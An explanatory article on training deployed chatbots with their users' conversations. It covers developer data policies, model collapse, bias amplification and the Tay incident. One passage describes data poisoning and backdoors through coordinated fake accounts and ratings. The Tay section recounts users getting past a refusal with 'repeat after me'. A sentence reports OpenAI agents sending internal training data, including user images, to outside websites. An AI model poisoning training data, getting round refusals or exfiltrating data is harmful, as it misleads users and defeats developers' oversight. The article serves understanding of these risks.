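# Training Deployed Language Models on Their Own Conversations: Bias Absorption, Data Poisoning and Safeguards

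## How a deployed model learns from its conversations

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, appends it and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. During training, a developer adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the model better predicts the training text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on language models trained further to answer people.

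Post-deployment training continues to adjust a model's weights after release, using conversations people have had with the model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three sources of training data: public internet text, data from partner companies, and information provided by users, human trainers and researchers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the models behind ChatGPT when Canadian privacy regulators opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Their long first stage of training, called pre-training, used the public web and licensed collections. A subset of users' chats was added at the second stage, fine-tuning, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). Fine-tuning is shorter than pre-training but strongly affects how the model behaves towards users, so a modest amount of data at this stage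 can change the manner of many replies.

### From log to release

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a spreadsheet formula returns an error. The model answers that a bracket is missing. The user replies that the bracket is there and the error remains. The model then suggests that one column holds text where the formula expects numbers, and the user thanks it and clicks thumbs-up.

The developer's servers log all of this. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, the log includes prompts, uploads, ratings, and Gemini's replies and intermediate reasoning steps. The developer then has to determine whether it may train on the conversation. If the user had chosen a temporary chat or had already switched training off, the spreadsheet exchange would normally not be used for training.

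Privacy filtering comes next. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it separated chats from user accounts and used a third-party tool to remove certain kinds of identifying information. Microsoft states that it removes names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details before training. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 28 policy documents, found that Microsoft was the only one of six large US developers whose policies described such a step for users' chats. These filters protect the people in the data but don't improve its quality, because they don't remove false or planted claims.

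The remaining conversations are still far more than a developer needs or wants, so a person or program selects from them. A developer might drop duplicates and abuse, or look for conversations in which the model did badly, since the model can learn the most from those. The selected conversations then need labels. Google sends a subset of Gemini chats to human reviewers, who judge whether the replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones. Google then trains its models on the suggestions. A reviewer reading the spreadsheet exchange might mark the first reply as wrong and write one that immediately asks about the column format. Labels can also come from the user, as the thumbs-up did, or from another model acting as a judge.

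The developer then trains the model, compares the new version with the old one on a fixed set of tests, and releases it if the results are good enough. The new version's conversations also enter the log. From the second round onwards, the log therefore contains replies that earlier conversations helped to shape, and messages from users who have got used to such replies.

Large companies seldom disclose this whole cycle, but *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) documents one case, including the Meta chatbot's consent box, rating buttons and methods for filtering out trolls.

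### What the model learns from each part of the record

The record contains model turns (what the model wrote), user turns (what the person wrote) and user feedback, which is any reaction that the developer treats as a signal. Feedback includes the thumbs-up, the complaint about the bracket and the thanks. In other conversations, it can include a repeated request or an abrupt departure. The same message can therefore count as both a user turn and feedback. How a message affects the model depends on the training method.

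Imitation training, which practitioners usually call supervised fine-tuning, makes the exact text in the data more probable. Write a conversation as a sequence of tokens *w*₁ to *w*_T. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

*θ* stands for the weights, and *p*_θ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, given everything before it. The switch *m*_t is 1 for tokens the model has to learn to write and 0 for tokens it only reads. A token the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one it gave a probability of 1/100 adds about 4.6. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, and the largest corrections come from text the model gave a low probability. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true or useful, so if the data contains the mistaken reply about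 the bracket with *m*_t set to 1, the model becomes a little more likely to blame brackets.

The switch *m*_t determines which side of the conversation the model copies. If it is 1 only on the model turns, the new version learns to write as the old version did, and the user turns serve as context. If it is also 1 on the user turns, the model learns to produce messages like the user's as well, including their spelling and opinions. Shuster and colleagues point out that copying the human side makes sense where both parties play similar roles, as in small talk or a game, but does not directly apply where people treat the bot as an assistant. Even as context, user turns influence training because they determine which questions the model practises on, in which languages and with what built-in assumptions.

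The simplest way to use a thumbs-up is to keep the replies that users liked and train the model to imitate them. Preference training also learns from disapproval. In one common method, the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict how people would rate a reply to a given prompt. The chatbot is then trained by reinforcement learning. It writes new replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more probable and those of low-scoring replies less probable. Developers generally add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because without it the chatbot tends to produce odd text that the reward model overrates. Other methods skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of replies to the same prompt, raising the probability of the reply people preferred relative to the other.

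In reinforcement learning, a program can score replies in place of human raters, for example by checking whether code runs or a sum is correct. Users can also provide feedback without clicking a rating button. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) derives a training signal from the user's next message alone.

Imitation reproduces errors in the text, while preference training reproduces errors in how replies were judged. If the spreadsheet user had thanked the model for a fix that only hid the problem, preference training would make the new version more likely to produce fixes like that. A reward model spreads such an error further because it applies what it learned from rated replies to prompts whose replies nobody rated.

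### Batches, continuous updates and memory

A developer can train a model in batches, collecting conversations for weeks or months before producing a new version, or continuously, making small updates as messages arrive. In research papers, "continual" can mean either. Shuster and colleagues used it for BlenderBot 3 and explained in a footnote that the training would happen "in successive large batches". Kleine Buening and colleagues describe two forms of their method, one that updates the model after each new user message and one that trains it on stored logs.

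Training in batches leaves time between a conversation and its effect on the model. During that time, a developer can look for coordinated accounts, discard a bad week of data, and test the candidate version before releasing it. Continuous updating lets the model pick up new facts and complaints sooner, but it shortens or removes the time for these checks. It also means that users are testing the model on the same day that their conversations train it.

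Users easily confuse either kind of training with memory, which works differently. A chatbot with a memory feature stores notes about a person as text, and the system adds the relevant notes to the model's input at the start of a later conversation. Retrieved documents, such as web pages or files, are also added to the input, and neither method changes the model's weights. Deleting the note or document ends its influence on new conversations. According to OpenAI's page on consumer data, ChatGPT's settings list memory under personalisation and permission to train under data controls.

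A change in the weights affects everyone who uses the new version, including people who never agreed to share a conversation and people in countries where the original users do not live. It can also affect answers on unrelated topics, because the model uses the same weights for every topic. OpenAI says its models do not store copies of training data but adjust their parameters to reflect patterns in it. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but it is a little too reassuring about the result. The company also says it removes duplicates to reduce the risk of a model repeating its training data, which implies that repetition can happen. Without a stored copy, a developer who wants to undo a harmful lesson has no entry to delete. The dependable remedies are to go back to an earlier version or to train again without the offending data.

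Deleting a conversation does not undo training that has already used it. Anthropic promises to exclude deleted conversations from future training, but this does not affect past training. In *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic warns that people's rights over the training dataset are limited and that requests about it are complex to carry out. King and colleagues note that a developer may continue to benefit from data it no longer holds, through models already trained on that data. They also mention three cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to delete algorithms along with the personal data used to develop them, though none of these companies was a large language model developer.

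### Drift, bias absorption and poisoning

Much of what a model learns from its users is what its developer hoped it would learn. The spreadsheet user, for example, was right about the bracket. Calling a change an error requires a standard for how the model should behave. That standard is usually the developer's intention, though users and regulators may dispute it.

Drift is a gradual, unintended change in a model's behaviour over successive updates. It can start with the model's own habits. If a version habitually opens its replies with a compliment, the log fills with compliments, and imitation training on that log strengthens the habit. When repeated training on model-written text reduces a model's variety and accuracy, researchers call this model collapse.

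Bias absorption is a model's drift towards the views, tone or errors of the users whose conversations the developer trained it on. Users can cause this drift without intending to. For example, if most users who ask about spreadsheets write the month before the day, a model trained on their conversations may come to assume that everyone does. It will then give wrong dates to users who write the day first, even though the previous version answered them correctly. The same can happen with political assumptions, medical folklore or a taste for flattery.

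In data poisoning, by contrast, someone deliberately places examples in the training data to change what the model learns. A group might open many accounts, ask about spreadsheet add-ons, and approve only the replies that recommend one product. A more ambitious attacker might try to train in a backdoor, which is a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or situation, called the trigger, appears.

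Poisoning differs from bias absorption in intent, which the training data does not record. A thousand sincere users who mistakenly press thumbs-down on a correct answer change the model in the same way as a thousand hired accounts that do so deliberately. A developer can sometimes tell the two groups apart by other evidence, such as when the accounts were opened or how similar their messages are. Some users fit neither description well, such as those who send a chatbot abuse because they find it funny and don't intend to affect its training, but their messages can still do damage.

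### Why developers want this data

The argument for accepting these risks starts with the limits of prompts and replies written by paid annotators. This data is often careful, but the annotators' instructions determine what it covers. Shuster and colleagues argue that it is unlikely to match the changing wishes of real users, and that developers lack the resources to collect it at the scale of a public service. Annotators write the questions they think people ask, while users bring problems nobody anticipated, such as a half-finished formula with an unfamiliar error message. Users also report whether the advice worked, which an annotator usually cannot do.

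Developers are also interested in chats because they are short of new training text. According to King and colleagues, developers have already taken most of the English text they can get from the open web, while conversations accumulate as people use the models. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the usual practice of discarding interactions a missed opportunity, and report gains on most of their tests from only 14,000 logged conversations.

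How much commercial models gain is harder to establish. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell users that sharing chats improves their models, but neither says by how much. The most independent judgement so far comes from the Canadian regulators, who accepted that training on chats had improved ChatGPT's replies and that the benefits were proportionate to the remaining privacy risk, though they relied heavily on OpenAI's written submissions and on interviews with its staff.

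The conversations cost nothing to elicit, but filtering and human review cost money. Google has a vast supply of chats but, according to its notice, still employs people to read some of them and write better answers. Shuster and colleagues also concede that ordinary users may not care enough to give useful feedback and that some will be hostile.

### What the companies permit themselves, and what they leave out

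Training on consumer chats is now the norm. King and colleagues concluded that all six developers they examined appear to do it by default. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI as tools that collect conversations to improve their responses. Policies differ between developers and change often. The rows for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon below are based on policies that King and colleagues read in May 2025.

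| Developer and chatbot | Training on consumer chats | What a user can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT (2026) | On by default | Opt out for new conversations; use temporary chats |
| Google, Gemini (2026) | On while the Keep Activity setting is on | Turn the setting off and send no feedback; use temporary chats |
| Anthropic, Claude (since August 2025) | Follows a choice at sign-up or in a pop-up; King and colleagues count it as on by default | Change the setting; use incognito chats; delete conversations |
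| Microsoft, Copilot (2025) | On by default | Opt out |
| Meta, Meta AI (2025) | On by default | No clear route |
| Amazon, Nova (2025) | Privacy policy silent; a notice in the chat interface allows it | Nothing specified |

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic adopted this position later. Until 2025, it trained on consumer chats only if users had explicitly agreed. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) asked every user of the Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether to allow training, and required them to choose if they wanted to keep using the service after October 8 of that year. Anthropic keeps the data of users who allow training for five years instead of 30 days, which gives a single conversation many more chances to enter a training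 run.

Business customers' conversations are not used for training by default. OpenAI excludes data from its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces and its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the model) unless the customer chooses to share it. Anthropic's consumer terms likewise do not apply to its commercial, government and education services. Some developers also have separate rules for minors. Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18, and when King and colleagues read Google's policy, Google trained on teenagers' chats only if the teenagers opted in.

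Companies apply separate data rules to feedback, which users may not expect. If a Gemini user sends feedback with Keep Activity off, Google still receives the associated conversation, with up to 24 hours of chats as context, and may use it to improve its models. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic also unlinks the feedback from the user's identity and does not combine it with that person's other conversations. This helps protect privacy, but it presumably makes it harder to detect one person sending many misleading ratings, unless the company checks for this before unlinking the feedback.

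These defaults determine whose habits the model can learn. The conversations come mainly from individual consumers who left the training setting unchanged or agreed to it, and from people who rate replies. Privacy-conscious users and most companies are missing.

Whether a default setting amounts to consent is disputed. Canada's federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent before training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on chats, because many users probably didn't know that their chats were used for training or that human trainers might read them. Quebec's regulator held that provincial law required the setting to be off by default.

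The policies cover permission to use conversations and contain very little about the training itself. OpenAI confirms that it may use both prompts and model responses, but not whether it ever trains a model to imitate the prompts. None of these policies includes the share of eligible chats that reaches training, how much a thumbs-up counts relative to a paid reviewer's verdict, how often new conversations are used to update the model, or what checks exist for coordinated manipulation. Withholding some of these details is defensible, because a published filter is easier to evade, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the process is careful. Jennifer King of Stanford, who led the 2025 policy study, said in ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that "we don't really know" what companies remove from the data or how they clean it.

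In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its software agents had sent data from internal training and testing systems to outside websites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that the company found 53 instances of ChatGPT users' images in that data, all from people who had not opted out of training.

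## Training on the model's own replies

Model turns usually make up most of a conversation log, but they contain less new information than the user's turns.

Suppose a model wrongly says that a museum closes on Mondays, and 1,000 users ask about its opening hours. The log then contains 1,000 false statements that all come from one error in the weights. Agreement among 1,000 travel guides would be good evidence, because at least some of their writers would have checked, but imitation training treats the model's repeated replies the same way it would treat the guides.

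Some model turns do contain outside information. The model may have read the museum's website before answering, or corrected itself after a user wrote that she was standing in the entrance hall on a Monday. Without such input, imitation adds no new facts. The copy is also inexact, because a finite log leaves out some of what the old version could have written, and chatbots often choose likely words at higher rates than the probabilities the model assigns them.

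### What a finite sample leaves out

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the first of these losses with a die. A fair die rolled ten times has about a one in six chance of never landing on 2. If that happens and the die is reweighted to match the ten rolls, the probability of a 2 becomes zero, and it stays zero however many more rounds of rolling and reweighting follow.

Words can disappear in the same way. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated how long a word survives when each model learns word frequencies only from the previous model's output. If the word occurs *λ* times in the original data, its chance of surviving *k* rounds is at least 1 − e^(−*λ*/*k*). A word that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive ten rounds, and one that occurs ten times has at least a 63% chance. A word that occurs once has about a 37% chance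 of vanishing in the first round. In practice, rare words are still affected first, but they become rarer rather than disappear, because neural language models never give a token a probability of exactly zero.

Resampling also narrows the spread of a quantity. Suppose the lengths of a chatbot's replies follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Draw *n* lengths from it and fit a new curve, using their average as the mean and their average squared distance from that average as the variance. Then draw the next *n* lengths from the new curve, and repeat. Each fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own average than to the true mean. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give the factor for one fit as (*n* − 1)/*n*. After *k* rounds, the expected variance is therefore

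$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{k}\sigma_0^2$$

With *n* = 100, each round removes 1% of the remaining variance, so about 37% of the original is left after 100 rounds. By then, very long and very short replies are rare, although nobody chose to remove them. With *n* = 10,000, 99% of the variance would be left after 100 rounds.

The standard correction for this bias is to divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. This keeps the expected variance constant, but only because a few runs in which the variance grows offset the many in which it shrinks. Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero over a number of rounds roughly proportional to *n*.

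### How sampling settings favour the likely answer

The second loss comes from temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a chatbot favours likely tokens. At temperature 1, the chatbot picks each token with the probability the model gives. At another temperature *T*, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1 widen the gap between likely and unlikely tokens, which tends to make replies more predictable.

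Take a question to which a model gives answer A with probability *p* = 0.6 and answer B otherwise. The share of A among the sampled replies is

$$p' = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.7, A appears in about 64% of replies. If the developer trains the next version to match those replies, that version gives A a probability of 64%. Sampling it at 0.7 produces A about 70% of the time, and another round of training and sampling raises this to 77%. After ten rounds, B appears less than once in a million replies.

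This improves the model if A is the correct answer to a sum, but if A and B are two reasonable readings of an ambiguous request, the model loses one of them for no reason. At temperature 1, the share would stay at 60% on average and move only by chance, typically by about 1.5 percentage points a round with 1,000 samples.

Human-written answers limit how far the share of A rises. If half of each round's training data came from people who chose A 60% of the time, the model's probability of A would settle at about 66%. If only a tenth came from them, it would settle at about 94%.

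### The collapse experiments and the reply to them

Researchers first worried about these effects because chatbots were filling the web with text that developers would collect to train later models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) distinguishes two stages of the resulting damage. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety. The paper attributes the damage mainly to finite samples, and also to imperfect training and to models that cannot represent the data exactly.

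In their language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for each 64-token block of the articles, and the next generation trained on those continuations. They measured the damage by perplexity on real text. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. When later generations trained on no original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

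The experiment was harsher than most real training. The model wrote its continuations with beam search, which looks for the most probable text instead of sampling, much like using a very low temperature. The worst results also came from discarding all the human text. When the researchers kept a random 10% of it in each generation, performance fell only slightly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that even with no human text kept, the error rose at first and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

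The most influential reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), compared replacing the old training data with keeping it. The researchers trained sequences of small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose round after round when each model's output replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to everything collected so far. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 made the models deteriorate faster when the data was replaced, as the example with answers A and B would suggest.

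Accumulation also produces larger training sets, which could have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore ran a third version, in which the training set grew just as fast but contained only the models' own output. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. So the original stories mattered, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them. In these experiments, "real" data meant the data the researchers wanted the models to match.

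A simple linear model explains all three results. Each round of fitting adds random error, and the outcome depends on how much of that error remains.

- If new data replaces old, every round adds the same amount, so after *i* rounds the total is proportional to *i*.
- If the generated set grows in step with the rounds, round *i* adds only 1/*i* as much. The total then grows like the logarithm of *i*, which is slow but has no limit.
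- If the data accumulates, the batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the pool, and its effect on the squared error is 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64.

In the example of reply lengths, if the developer keeps the first 100 real lengths and adds each later batch to them, Turgeman and Tirer's bound implies that the expected variance never falls below 98% of the original, even if every later batch is generated.

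A bounded error can still be larger than the developer would like. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which accumulating generated data produced a worse final model than training on the real data alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulation, the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

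### What later work concludes

Part of the dispute was over the definition of model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any increase in error to the complete loss of variety. They consider the catastrophic versions unlikely as long as developers keep their human data and add to it. They do expect models to lose rare content, though nobody can yet predict how fast, and they note that this can harm marginalised groups most. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also reports that performance on rare subjects deteriorates early.

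Two recent results reach different conclusions about how much human data is enough because they make different assumptions about the generator. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) starts from the earlier finding, known as strong model collapse, that even a small share of generated data leaves an error that no amount of further data removes. Turgeman and Tirer prove that any fixed share of new human data, however small, eventually brings the estimate to the truth. The error is permanent if the generated data has the same flaws however much of it the developer collects. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, each round refits the generator to a pool containing new human data, so its flaws shrink as well. A chatbot's mistake about the museum is more like the first case, unless some of the human data mentions the museum.

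Improvement can also take a very long time. Turgeman and Tirer show that if less than half of each new batch is model-generated, the estimated mean improves as fast as it would with human data alone. Above half, progress slows sharply. In their model, when 90% of each batch is model-generated, running 100 times as many rounds reduces the squared error only about 2.5-fold, compared with 100-fold for human data alone.

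A model can also learn safely from text generated by a source that is not itself drifting. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. It finds that collapse depends on whether a model receives data, directly or through other models, from an unstable source. A model trained entirely on a stable model's output does not collapse.

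### When a feedback loop amplifies a bias

Besides reducing variety, a loop can exaggerate a tendency in the original data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyzes when this happens. In its set-up, people supply all the inputs, such as photographs or the openings of sentences. In each round, people also supply the correct outputs for *m* new examples, while the current model supplies its own outputs for another *k*. The developer adds both groups to the data and retrains the model.

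Some photographs of women in hospitals give no clue whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. If two-thirds of the labels in a dataset of such photographs are "nurse", a model that always gives the most probable label will call every one of the women a nurse, and the share of nurses will rise well above two-thirds once its labels enter the data. A model that samples labels in proportion to their probability will call about two-thirds of them nurses, so the share will stay about the same.

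Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the model's outputs are about as biased as its training data. Let *δ* be the largest gap between the two. They prove that the bias of the model's outputs, however many rounds pass, differs from that of the human data by at most

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With 1,000 human-written and 4,000 model-written examples per round, the multiplier is 5, so a gap of 2 percentage points can grow to at most 10. With equal numbers of each, the limit is 4 points. As *m* approaches zero, the limit grows without bound.

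Two image experiments show how much the initial gap between a model's predictions and its training data matters. In one, half of the training pictures were of dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, its share of "dog" predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. In the other, the model had to identify the gender of people doing activities that the dataset associated with women. About 70% of the people in those pictures were labelled female, but the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, and this rose to 97% after 16 rounds. For activities associated with men, the predictions similarly became more male.

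In the dog experiment, the classifier became more accurate during those rounds because it had more data, but its bias also grew. Anyone who relies on a single overall score could miss such an increase in bias.

The language experiment comes closest to training on a chat log. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to complete the openings of sentences that people had written. The model wrote 80% of the new completions in each round. With a form of random sampling, the average number of quotation marks in a completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, exceeding the bound. Taori and Hashimoto's explanation is that a language model using beam search is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

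Amplification can also make the output look better. In that experiment, 23% of the human text was toxic, compared with 14.5% of the first model's completions and 11.5% under beam search. This is the same kind of error as the quotation marks, because the output moved further from the model's data in the direction of its existing bias, even though a developer would probably welcome the drop in toxicity.

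### What selection adds

Developers rarely train on every reply. When they choose which replies to keep, they add information that the replies did not contain, namely the selector's judgement. If a program tests the code in each reply and keeps only what passes, the new version learns from solutions that work, even if the old version found them only one time in ten. A check against the museum's website would remove all 1,000 wrong answers.

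*Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk* (Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues, 2024) compared training on all of a model's own dialogues with training on a filtered subset. One language model played a customer, and another played an agent, such as a shopkeeper or a doctor, who had to work through a fixed series of questions. Training the agent on all of about 9,000 dialogues raised the average number of completed steps only from 2.15 to 2.22. Training only on dialogues with at least five completed steps, or on the most complete 5%, gave the best results. Stricter filters did less well, probably because they left too little data. Variety fell in every case, even when training helped.

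Text from outside the model can serve the same purpose as an outside check. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web pages and generated text. When a third of the mixture was web pages that a model had rephrased, training reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than with web pages alone, at least with larger amounts of data. Textbook-style chapters that a model had written from short outlines led to clearly higher error when used alone, and a mixture containing two-thirds of them also did worse than web pages alone. The rephrased pages kept the facts and variety of their human sources, while most of the textbooks' content came from the model.

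*It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company Pleias and several universities, took grounding further by training models entirely on questions, answers and reasoning generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. With the same amount of computing, these models outscored comparable models trained on web documents or Wikipedia itself by 11 to 17 percentage points.

*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) reports a result that is harder for sceptics to explain. A model improved at programming after fine-tuning on its own solutions, with no check on whether they worked. One possible reason is that this training makes the model's most likely answer even more likely, as in the example with answers A and B. That helps if the most likely answer is usually right, as it may be for many programming problems. It would not help with facts the model has wrong, and repeating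 the process could still narrow the range of its answers.

Every filter also adds a bias toward the outputs it selects. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes an earlier finding that selecting outputs with a reward model turns repeated retraining into implicit preference training. The original human data then has less influence on the resulting model.

Training a model on its own replies becomes risky when the model also selects which replies to use. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) summarises research in which leading language models could recognise their own outputs and tended to rate them above others. Models that were better at recognising their outputs showed a stronger bias, and fine-tuning could increase both. A model's own answer is sometimes the better one, so researchers measure the bias by comparing the model's verdict with that of people or of models that wrote neither answer.

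Models may favour their own text only because it is predictable to them and they give predictable text higher scores. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by comparing outputs that were equally familiar to the judge. On a measure where 1 means no self-preference, the figure for the most familiar outputs was 1.48 on a programming benchmark and 1.03 on a medical one. For programming answers that the judge recognised as its own, it was 1.88.

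When a model trains on its own replies, a wrong answer that it rates highly enters the next round's data, and the next version is then more likely to give that answer and to rate it highly. The selection step can miss the error because the same weights generate and rate the replies. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a small model that chose its own lessons every night. Over a simulated year, the model improved at first and then declined.

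### From web text to chat logs

Much of the reassuring evidence comes from pre-training. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, Kang and colleagues, and *It's All Training* all trained models from scratch, and Schaeffer and colleagues limited their forecast to pre-training on web data. Kang and colleagues also tested only one round, so they did not test what happens when the next model trains on the last one's output. Shumailov and colleagues, Taori and Hashimoto (in their language experiment), and Ulmer and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, which is closer to post-deployment training.

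Sampling error affects both pretraining and fine-tuning, but it is a greater concern for chat logs because fine-tuning sets are far smaller than the public web. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that, in a simple model of the process, total collapse would take trillions of model generations because the web contains about a quadrillion tokens. Kleine Buening and colleagues, by comparison, obtained their gains from 14,000 conversations. The error for a rare subject depends on how many of those conversations concern it, and a regional tax rule or a minority language might appear in only a handful.

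Accumulation is also less promising here, because it depends on human examples of what the model is learning to write. Chat logs contain plenty of human writing, but most of it is questions and complaints. In Taori and Hashimoto's formula, a new question that the model answers counts towards *k*. Only human-written replies, such as the improved answers that Google's reviewers suggest, count towards *m*. A log can therefore gain millions of user messages while the share of replies written by humans stays close to zero. Taori and Hashimoto's bound also assumes that people keep sending the same kinds of input whatever the model does, which is doubtful for a chatbot with regular users.

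A chat log records who wrote each turn. These labels are imperfect, because users paste in text from chatbots, but they are much better than anything available for the open web. Turgeman and Tirer assume that nobody can tell human and generated text apart, since reliable detection remains unsolved. With chat logs, the developer can exclude the model turns from the loss, limit their share, or mix in anchor data, a fixed set of trusted examples.

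Shumailov and colleagues expected data from genuine human interactions with language models to become more valuable as generated text spread. In a chat log, that value lies mainly in the user turns, which show directly what people ask and how they write. User turns much less often show what a good reply would be.

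## Learning to write like the users

A model that learns to imitate user turns anyway picks up the users' habits and opinions along with their knowledge.

### What the user's side of a chat contains

Some researchers deliberately make models imitate users in order to test chatbots. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained language models to write the user's side of 343,951 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For comparison, the researchers also tried the more common method of asking an ordinary chatbot to play a user. They had to instruct that chatbot to spread its request over several messages, keep them short and make occasional typing mistakes. A model trained on user turns can learn these habits from the data.

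The researchers got better results when they started from a base model, which has only been pre-trained, than from one already trained to follow instructions. This suggests that the habits of a good assistant interfere with writing like a user, and presumably learning to write like a user also interferes with being a good assistant.

How much of the users' writing style reaches the assistant's replies depends on how the developer labels the turns. If the training data labels who wrote each message, the model learns to write messages like "make it shorter" in the user's turns and can still answer properly in its own. The two roles share the same weights, though, so each can influence the other to some extent. If the developer removes the labels or swaps the roles, the model learns to write users' messages as its own replies. When asked to improve a CV, it might then reply "make it shorter",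 because users often write that.

Copying users works better when both sides of a chat have the same task, as in LIGHT, a role-playing game in which people and models both play characters. A model playing a blacksmith needs the same kinds of lines as a person playing one. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) reports that training on the human players' lines improved the model a great deal. The game also scored players on how well they stayed in character, and most of them wrote good dialogue.

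A developer can also use user turns in training without teaching the assistant to imitate them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) fine-tuned one model on WildChat's user messages, then had it play the user while another model was trained as the assistant. The messages came from people talking to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. To test whether the assistant could work with other people, the researchers built a second simulated user from conversations with different chatbots in a different period.

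### Tay

Microsoft's Tay is the best-known example of a chatbot going wrong among its users, but very little is publicly known about what it learned from them. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 with small talk, so users' messages were at least the right kind of text for it to copy. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* quotes an interview from before the release in which the Microsoft researcher Kati London said, "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets." Within a day, Tay had denied the Holocaust and insulted a game developer who was already a target of online abuse. Microsoft took it offline after more than 96,000 tweets.

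Many of Tay's worst tweets required no learning. The Verge's article from that week, preserved as *Report 918* in the AI Incident Database, found that users had typed "repeat after me" and Tay had copied whatever came next. BuzzFeed News described one user who tried to provoke Tay into an antisemitic remark, got a refusal, and then succeeded with this command.

Tay also produced offensive replies that were not copies. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler". Within 15 hours, it both called feminism a cancer and wrote that it loved feminism. Such contradictions suggest that Tay was reusing phrases from many people rather than acquiring an ideology.

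Those phrases may not have come from that day's users. Microsoft had built Tay from public data it described as "modeled, cleaned, and filtered", and the line about Gervais may have been in that data. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* also said it was unclear how much Tay had learned from the hostility around it.

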